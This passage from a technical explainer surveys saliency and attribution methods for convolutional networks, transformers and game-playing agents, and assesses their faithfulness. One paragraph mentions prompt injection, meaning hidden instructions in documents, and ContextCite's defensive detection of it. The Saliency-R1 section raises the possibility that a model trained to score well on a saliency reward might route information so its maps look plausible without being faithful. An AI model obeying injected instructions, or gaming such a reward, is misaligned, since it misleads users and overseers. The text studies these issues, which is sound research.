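Gradient methods score every pixel and often produce speckle. Class activation methods avoid this by working at the last convolutional layer, where a typical network has reduced the image to 49 or 196 locations. Masking methods extend occlusion by hiding many parts of the image at once, in many combinations. Most masking methods need only the network's outputs.

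### Class activation mapping

In many networks of the early 2010s, the last feature maps fed into several fully connected layers, where every unit depends on every location. This made it hard to work out what each location had contributed. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed these layers. In their networks, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and a single linear layer turns the averages into class scores. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of locations, and $w_k^c$ the weight from feature map $k$ to class $c$. Then

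$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the class activation map (CAM). Each entry multiplied by $1/Z$ is exactly what that location adds to the class score.

The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. With a 14 by 14 grid and a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation fills in the values between cells, so the smooth outline of a hot spot comes from the enlargement, not the network.

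Unlike many gradient maps, these maps change visibly with the class. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. On the ImageNet localisation task, which doesn't test faithfulness, the best version had a top-5 error of 37.1%, compared with 46.4% for gradient maps.

The drawback is that most networks must be modified first. Zhou and colleagues replaced the top layers and then trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. For VGG, a widely used classifier, this raised the top-5 classification error only slightly, from 11.4% to 12.2%. However, the map then explains the modified network rather than the original.

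### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, removed the need for retraining by taking the weights from gradients:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Backpropagate from the class score to that layer, which gives one gradient for each location in each feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight.
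4. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient of the class score is the same at every position in a feature map, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, except for a constant factor and the ReLU.

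Grad-CAM probably became a common default because it works on almost any convolutional network without changing it, and needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It can explain any differentiable output, including a word in an image caption, and it produces smooth patches that usually fall on the object named. It later passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests.

Grad-CAM has helped to find real faults in networks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using photographs from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they balanced the training set by gender, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The first network's errors were also evidence of the fault, since it had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses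 for doctors.

Their direct test of faithfulness was less convincing. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods, but a correlation of 0.254 means one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other.

In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they described as robustness to adversarial noise. It also means that a clear map for a class is not evidence that the network assigns that class a high probability.

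### When averaging reverses the evidence

Step 3 of Grad-CAM discards the differences between gradients at different locations. Consider a network whose last convolutional layer has one feature map with two locations. The activations are (1, 2), and a final linear layer multiplies them by 3 and −1:

$$S = 3 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 2 = 1$$

The first location contributes +3 to the class score and the second contributes −2, so setting the second activation to zero would raise the score from 1 to 3. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, 3 and −1, to get 1, then multiplies the activations, 1 and 2, by this average to get the map (1, 2). The second location is therefore the brightest, even though it lowers the class score. The final ReLU doesn't remove it, because averaging the gradients has already removed the minus sign.

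Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, repaired this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example this gives (3, −2), which is correct. They proved that the map is exact if it is computed from the network's last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows that layer. The entries then sum to the class score minus the bias.

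HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover earlier layers, or networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG. The formula is gradient times input, with feature maps in place of pixels, so saturation can cause the same problem as before when nonlinear layers follow. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets use global average pooling, which makes HiResCAM and Grad-CAM identical at the last convolutional layer. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling.

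On those variants, the faithful map, HiResCAM, often looked less focused on the object than Grad-CAM. Online workers compared the two maps for 250 image-class pairs, and for 18 of 20 classes they more often judged Grad-CAM to be more focused. For sofas, the split was 80% to 13%. On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn object outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1%. Anyone choosing between the methods by eye would probably have picked the less faithful one. The consequences could be worse in medicine. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had used the heart and body wall to find lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

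### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for this kind of error by building a network in which part of the image could not affect the output. They removed the last pooling layer from a VGG16 network, which left a 14 by 14 grid, and kept every weight between the bottom nine rows of the grid and the first fully connected layer at zero throughout training. As a result, the network's output did not depend on the bottom 54 rows of pixels, which make up 24% of the image. The network still reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for an unmasked version.

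They made two sets of 100 test images. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind part. Images in one set were made by joining pieces of two photographs, and those in the other came from an image generator. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the blind part and divided it by the same measure for the whole map. A correct map scores 0%, and a uniformly bright one scores 49%.

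| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set the weights without gradients, by masking the image or switching off feature maps and recording the change in output. They fail too, because they still give each feature map a single weight, which applies in the blind part as well as the visible part. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau's *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, from IJCAI 2025, reports the same experiment and the same numbers, so it isn't a replication.

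Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in a small network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't black, even in the blind half. This theorem is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network. With random weights, the total at each location is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average is positive because the ReLU sets negative totals to zero.

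HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, even though the network could use all but the bottom 24%. Cells in the upper rows of the grid respond to pixels well below them, so the strip in between can affect the network's output, but an enlarged map can never highlight it.

This problem affects every method in this family, because enlarging the grid assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. A cell's receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence it, is often far larger. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that in the worst case the map misses the pixel responsible for a prediction. Draelos and Carin considered the enlargement acceptable because convolutional networks usually preserve the layout of the image.

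Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, examined how far this holds. They changed an image in small gradient steps to push the activations at one cell towards zero, then looked at which pixels had changed. In a ResNet-101 shown a bear, some cells depended on the head or an ear, but others depended on the body and the background. In the shallowest of three face-recognition networks, cells mostly depended on the areas beneath them, but in the two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. The examples are few, and the procedure resembles an adversarial attack, so it may find pixels that can change a cell's activations rather than those that normally determine them. Still, these results are a good reason not to read fine detail into an enlarged map from a deep network.

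### LIME and RISE

A user who can send images to a model but can't inspect its weights has to rely on masking. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes copies with random selections of superpixels painted grey and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible:

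$$\min_g \sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is a masked copy, $z'$ is its list of visible superpixels, and $D$ is the distance between $z$ and the original $x$. The coefficients of $g$ are the superpixels' scores. LIME first selects a small number of superpixels, ten in the published image example, and fits coefficients only for those.

The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how much distant copies count in the fit, so it can change the scores. In the earlier example $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), the output falls to 0 only when both inputs are hidden. If all four masks count equally, the fit gives each input a score of 0.5. If $\sigma$ is very small, the copy with both inputs hidden hardly counts, and both scores approach zero, which is also what the gradient gives.

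Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can express the reason. They also suggested reporting how well the linear model fits the masked copies, so that users can tell when the scores are a poor summary. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took around ten minutes in 2016. Faster hardware has cut the time, but the method still needs hundreds or thousands of model calls.

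RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) introduced in *RISE*, does without superpixels and the linear fit. It drops random cells from a coarse grid, enlarges the grid into a soft-edged mask, shifts it slightly at random, and multiplies the image by it. Missing pixels therefore become black, if zero stands for black. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares explanation methods based on removing features, gives the score of pixel $i$ as

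$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\, M_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}$$

where $M$ is the random mask. If masks contained only zeros and ones, this would be the average output over the masks that keep pixel $i$. One consequence is that zero has no special meaning on a RISE map. Add a third input that the model ignores to the two-input example, and keep each input half the time. The two real inputs score 1, but the irrelevant one scores 0.75, which is just the average output over all masks. Only the differences between scores carry information.

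RISE usually takes thousands of model calls. Because it averages over random masks, its noise falls with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the noise takes four times as many. *RISE* reports better results than existing methods on automatic tests, but those tests also remove or restore pixels, so they resemble what the method computes.

### SHAP and the meaning of a missing pixel

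Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP all explain an output as a constant plus one score for each feature. They asked which scores of this form satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley values from game theory, which also underlie the Shapley–Shubik method, qualify:

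$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the set, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In the two-input example, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. (The theorem in the paper prints the weights wrongly, and for the full set of features they would require the factorial of −1.)

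An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, about a million for 20 superpixels. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a sample of masks and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that recover the Shapley values if every mask is included:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The harder problem is defining $v(S)$, because an image classifier has no way to represent a missing feature. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the expected output given the visible features, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. This is hard to estimate, so in practice they assumed that features are independent and drew the missing ones from the data without regard to the visible ones. If the model is also linear, the missing features can be set to their average values. Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and independent versions generally give different Shapley values unless the features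 are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

Whether missing inputs are drawn conditionally or independently affects faithfulness. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data the two are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. At (1, 1), the conditional version gives each input a score of 0.25, because $x_2$ alone is enough to predict the output. Drawing the missing input independently gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0, which matches what the model uses. But drawing pixels independently produces images unlike the model's training data, which is also the objection to Shapley–Shubik.

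Choosing what to put in place of hidden pixels is also difficult in masking methods, and there is less theory to guide the choice. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares add sharp edges, which may resemble features of some class, and that blurring may leave enough information for a modern network to recognise the object.

### Learned masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for one good mask instead of averaging over many random ones. They looked for a small region whose removal lowers the class score as much as possible, and removed pixels by blurring them or replacing them with noise or a constant colour. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a general form that covers this method and several successors:

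$$\min_m\; \lambda_{\text{out}}\, L_{\text{out}}\big(f(x \odot (1-m))\big) + \lambda_{\text{in}}\, L_{\text{in}}\big(f(x \odot m)\big) + R(m)$$

The mask $m$ is near 1 where the image matters. The first term rewards a mask if removing the region it selects ruins the prediction, and the second rewards it if that region alone preserves the prediction. $R$ penalises large and ragged masks, since otherwise selecting the whole image would be an easy solution. Gradient descent on the mask takes perhaps a few hundred forward and backward passes for each image. Alternatively, one can train a second network to produce masks, and each new map then takes a single pass through both networks.

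The search can also find adversarial masks, which change the output by exploiting quirks of the network rather than by hiding the evidence. The smoothness penalty makes this harder. It also helps to keep training the classifier on masked images and to optimise the masks against a pool of its past versions. With one pair of objectives, this lowered Phang and colleagues' localisation error from 35.7% to 33.4%. But they acknowledged that such a mask shows what could matter to any classifier of this kind and may not explain a particular one. For auditing a specific model, optimising the masks against that model alone is more appropriate, despite the higher localisation error.

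### Comparing the families

In the table, a model call means one run on one image. The costs exclude any retraining.

| Family | Access needed | Resolution | Cost of one map | Main known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods | Gradients down to the pixels | Single pixels | One backward pass, or typically 20 to 300 for Integrated Gradients | Saturation and speckle |
| CAM, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | Last feature maps, plus final weights or gradients | Often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells | One forward pass and at most part of a backward pass | Cells respond to pixels outside their squares; Grad-CAM also averages away the sign of the evidence |
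| LIME | Outputs only | Superpixels | Hundreds to thousands of calls | Scores depend on the superpixels and the kernel width |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only, plus data to fill gaps | Usually superpixels | $2^d$ calls if exact, often thousands with sampling | Scores depend on the definition of "missing" |
| RISE | Outputs only | Soft, coarse cells | Usually thousands of calls | Sampling noise, and no meaningful zero |
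| Learned masks | Gradients down to the mask | Depends on the smoothness penalty | Hundreds of forward and backward passes, or one pass with a trained masking network | Masks can exploit quirks of the network |

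## Using heatmaps on transformers, text and game-playing agents

Researchers designed most of these methods for convolutional networks that take one image and return one score per class. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models, mix information from distant parts of the input in every layer. A language model also produces a long series of outputs instead of one.

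A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image. Each token has a vector, and each layer updates the vectors in two steps. The first step, attention, computes three shorter vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and averages the values using those weights. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ as the length of a key,

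$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Row $j$ of $A$ holds the attention weights of token $j$, which sum to 1. A layer runs this attention step several times in parallel, in units called heads. The second step, a feed-forward block, processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to its input vector through a residual connection.

### Attention maps and rollout

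A transformer already computes attention weights when it processes an input, so they can be displayed as a saliency map with little extra work. A raw attention map typically takes the last layer's weights for the token used to predict the output, averages them over the heads, and colours the input accordingly. But these weights refer to positions in the last layer, and by then the vector at each position also contains information from other tokens.

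Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traced the weights back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, mixes each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R^{(l)} = \hat{A}^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

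Suppose a two-layer model reads a summary token followed by "dull" and "film", and takes its answer from the summary token. In layer 2, that token's attention weights are (0, 0.2, 0.8), so the raw map highlights "film". In layer 1, "film" gave "dull" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, and each of the other tokens gave itself all the weight. After mixing with the identity matrix, the rollout for the summary token is

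$$(0.5,\; 0.1,\; 0.4) \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = (0.5,\; 0.26,\; 0.24)$$

"Dull" now scores slightly higher than "film". Its score is 0.26, of which 0.16 comes through the position of "film". *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that the matrix product sums over all paths between two tokens, multiplying the weights along each path.

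Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout, 0.69 for the first layer's raw attention and 0.29 for the last layer's. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They also warned that rollout favours early tokens in models where each token can attend only to those before it, as in most chatbots.

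Neither kind of map is specific to a class. Rollout uses only attention weights, which the network computes before its output layer scores any class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it can highlight a token that has a large weight but contributes almost nothing because its value vector is close to zero. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) makes the maps class-specific by weighting each head with relevance scores and gradients for the chosen class, and it removes negative contributions.

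### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before rollout appeared, two groups had argued about whether attention explains anything. Their experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce one hidden state per word. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The mean rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

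Next they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

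Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder was responsible, because each hidden state can carry information about all the other words. If the state at "was" also encodes "waste", attention can move from "waste" to "was" without losing the information about "waste". In that case, their result shows that a weight on a hidden state isn't a weight on the word at that position. Rollout tries to solve the same problem across layers.

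Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative weights came from no actual model. An average film review in the data had 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests:

1. They froze the weights to be equal for every word. On two news datasets this hardly lowered performance, so those models did not need attention, and the datasets could not settle the question.
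2. They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without any adversary. For texts without diabetes it already varied a lot.
3. They trained a complete second model to give the same predictions with different attention. This worked on all four remaining datasets, but the differences were smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search.
4. They used the weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its context.

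In the fourth test, on film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905, compared with 0.863 for equal weights and 0.700 for adversarial ones. Trained attention therefore picks out words that are useful for the task. But this is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because this particular network may not have relied on those words. The third test is more relevant to faithfulness, and there Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that alternative weights exist and should make researchers cautious.

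Later work also questioned the trained adversary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversary must copy even the original model's mistakes, which encourages it to learn the same patterns in the data and therefore similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary failed to find different attention for question answering and inference. Attention may be more constrained on those tasks, or the search may have been too weak.

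### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids the class problem, because it starts from one chosen output and works backwards. Its basic rule assumes fixed weights, though, and in attention the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. An adaptation from 2022, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. The half that reaches the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. With inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, their rule is

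$$R_{x_i} = x_i \Big( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \Big)$$

Relevance passes unchanged through the layers that rescale each vector. The whole calculation costs about as much as one backward pass.

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by removing tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most. The score is the area between the two output curves, so higher is better.

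| Method | Vision transformer | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

SmoothGrad and rollout did worse than a random order at explaining next-word predictions, so a method that works well on images may not work well on text. On the vision transformer, most of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP came from a separate noise-reducing rule. When Achtibat and colleagues added that rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06.

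*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds that AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication, because it splits relevance equally between the two factors of each product. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are (12, 6, 6). The paper also compares two small digit classifiers that compute the same function in different orders, and their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79.

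They also compared the maps with the effect of removing one token at a time from BERT, a language model from 2018. The correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP on short film reviews, and 0.25 and 0.26 on long ones. You and colleagues treat single removals as the reference, but their own results give a reason to doubt that choice. When they removed tokens cumulatively, the ranking from single removals separated relevant from irrelevant tokens less well than either LRP variant did. A likely reason is redundancy, as with the face that a network could recognise from either eye.

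*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations for transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, add relevance for the encoding of word order, which earlier versions of LRP had left out. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the LRP rules to the computation graph that training software already records, so that each architecture doesn't need a new implementation.

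### Removing passages from the context

A user who gives a language model several documents and a question often wants to know which passages led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer this in much the same way as LIME, with sentences in place of superpixels:

1. Generate the answer with the full context.
2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability one half, and compute the probability that the model would still produce the same answer. Repeat this at least 32 times.
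3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences are present.

With $v_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $f(v)$ as the probability of the original answer, the model is

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are the scores. The fit favours setting most of them to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Random subsets also handle redundancy better than single removals, because if two sentences state the same fact, about a quarter of the subsets lack both.

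These scores identify the text that caused an answer, which may not be text that supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and says something false as a result, that sentence should still score highly. Because the scores track causes, they are useful against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of cases. Summed attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so whether raw attention works may depend on the model.

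Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used removals to find out which attention heads to trust. Their method, AT2, scores a passage $s$ as

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the passage while the model writes its answer. They fitted the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ to the measured effects of removals on 2,000 training examples, at a cost of about 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer, even on a model where averaging the heads failed. In the 2019 dispute, each network had one attention layer and the question was whether to believe it. A large transformer has hundreds of heads, and AT2's results indicate that some of them are good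 predictors of what the model depends on, provided that someone has calibrated them against interventions.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason about images in writing. Its method uses every head's attention to an image region to predict the effect of removing that region. For a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, this gives 1,152 numbers per region. The predictor is trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. This is a weakness, because people most need an explanation when the model is wrong, and the heads may behave differently then.

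### Rewarding a model for its heatmap

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, went further and used saliency maps to train a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Their map adds up what each image token contributes directly to the score of an output word:

$$c_p = \sum_{l,h} \alpha^{l,h}_p \; u^\top W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h} x_p^{l-1}$$

Here $\alpha^{l,h}_p$ is the attention weight on image token $p$, $x_p^{l-1}$ is that token's vector, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $u$ converts the result into a score for the word. The map drops negative contributions. Because the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the method also multiplies the attention from answer to reasoning by the attention from reasoning to image, much as rollout does.

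The reward has three parts: one for a correct answer, one for the required format, and one for the share of the map that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant part of the image. The model produces eight answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. A comparison model trained in a similar way without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so less than half of the gain comes from the reward. Because the reward directly targets this share, a higher value shows only that the training worked as intended. On nine question-answering benchmarks, the model scored on average 1.5% higher than the comparison model.

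Gong and colleagues describe the result as more faithful reasoning, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, agreement with a human-drawn box measures plausibility. The share inside the box can rise in two ways. The model may come to depend more on the boxed region, which would make the model better but the map no more faithful. Or the model may route information from elsewhere through the tokens inside the box. The image encoder mixes patches before the language model receives them, so a token inside the box can carry information about the background, which the map would attribute to the box. Gong and colleagues count only direct contributions, citing earlier findings that indirect ones are small. Those findings came from models trained without this reward, and training with it can change the indirect contributions.

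The higher accuracy is some evidence that the model uses more relevant parts of the image, but it doesn't show that the maps are accurate. Gong and colleagues tested the map by deleting and restoring pixels, and it matched or beat most alternatives. But the tests in the body of the paper used the base model, before training with the reward. A direct test would cover the boxed region and the background in turn, before and after training. If the reward made the model depend more on the box, covering the box should reduce accuracy more after training, and covering the background should reduce it less. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence supports only more plausible maps and a modest gain in the model's accuracy.

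### Scoring the parts inside a model

Gradients can be used to score a network's internal components as well as pixels or words. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stops relevance propagation at the attention heads and uses it to rank them. Attribution patching also scores internal components, using gradients to approximate activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then copies one component's activation from the first run into the second and records how the output changes. This measures the component's effect directly, but requires a separate run for every component.

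Nanda (2023), who introduced attribution patching, replaced these runs with a first-order estimate. If $a$ is a component's activation in the first run, $a'$ its activation in the second, and $L$ the output measure,

$$\Delta L \approx (a - a') \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{a'}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. This is gradient times input with the second run as the baseline, so saturation can again hide components. If two components act as $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the earlier example $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the estimate is correct when their values in the second run are (0, 0), but both seem irrelevant when those values are (1, 1).

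Researchers therefore use the estimates to choose candidate components and then patch those directly. This catches false alarms but not components whose effects were wrongly estimated to be near zero. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces such misses to saturated attention and to direct and indirect effects that cancel out, and proposes a correction for each.

Achtibat and colleagues also intervened on neurons that AttnLRP had ranked highly. The language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This shows that the amplified neuron can steer the output, but amplifying almost any influential neuron would do that. Switching off the "cold" neuron alone would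 be a better test of the original attribution.

### Claims about game-playing agents

Agents trained to play video games receive the screen as an image and choose an action, so researchers applied image saliency methods to them with little change, but made more ambitious claims about the results. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall. Saliency maps often highlighted the tunnel, and some researchers concluded that the agent had learned to aim for it.

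Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, noted that few papers had tested such claims by experiment. They ran tests on versions of Atari games in which a researcher can change individual objects on the screen. If the agent aims at tunnels, a tunnel on the other side should be just as salient. When they mirrored the bricks from left to right, the pattern around the tunnel did not carry over, whether or not they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The agent may have learned something about one familiar arrangement of the screen, but the general claim about tunnels was wrong.

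In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it to choose its moves. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, lowered it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes made the agent play worse by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The score did matter to the agent, but the maps did not show how much each change would harm its play. A third claim, that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach, also failed because an enemy's saliency had little relation to its distance from the agent.

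These failures don't prove that the maps were unfaithful. A map of a single frame can correctly mark the tunnel as important, but "the agent aims for tunnels" is a claim about what the agent would do on screens it has not yet seen. Researchers have to change the game to test that claim.

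## Deciding which question the map should answer

Readers of a map of a single photograph can go wrong in the same way as the researchers who generalised from one Breakout screen, because they use a bright patch to answer three different questions:

- Small change: if these pixels changed slightly, how would the class score change?
- Division: how much of the difference between the output on this image and the output on a baseline belongs to each part of the image?
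- Replacement: what would the output be if this region were missing, or showed something else?

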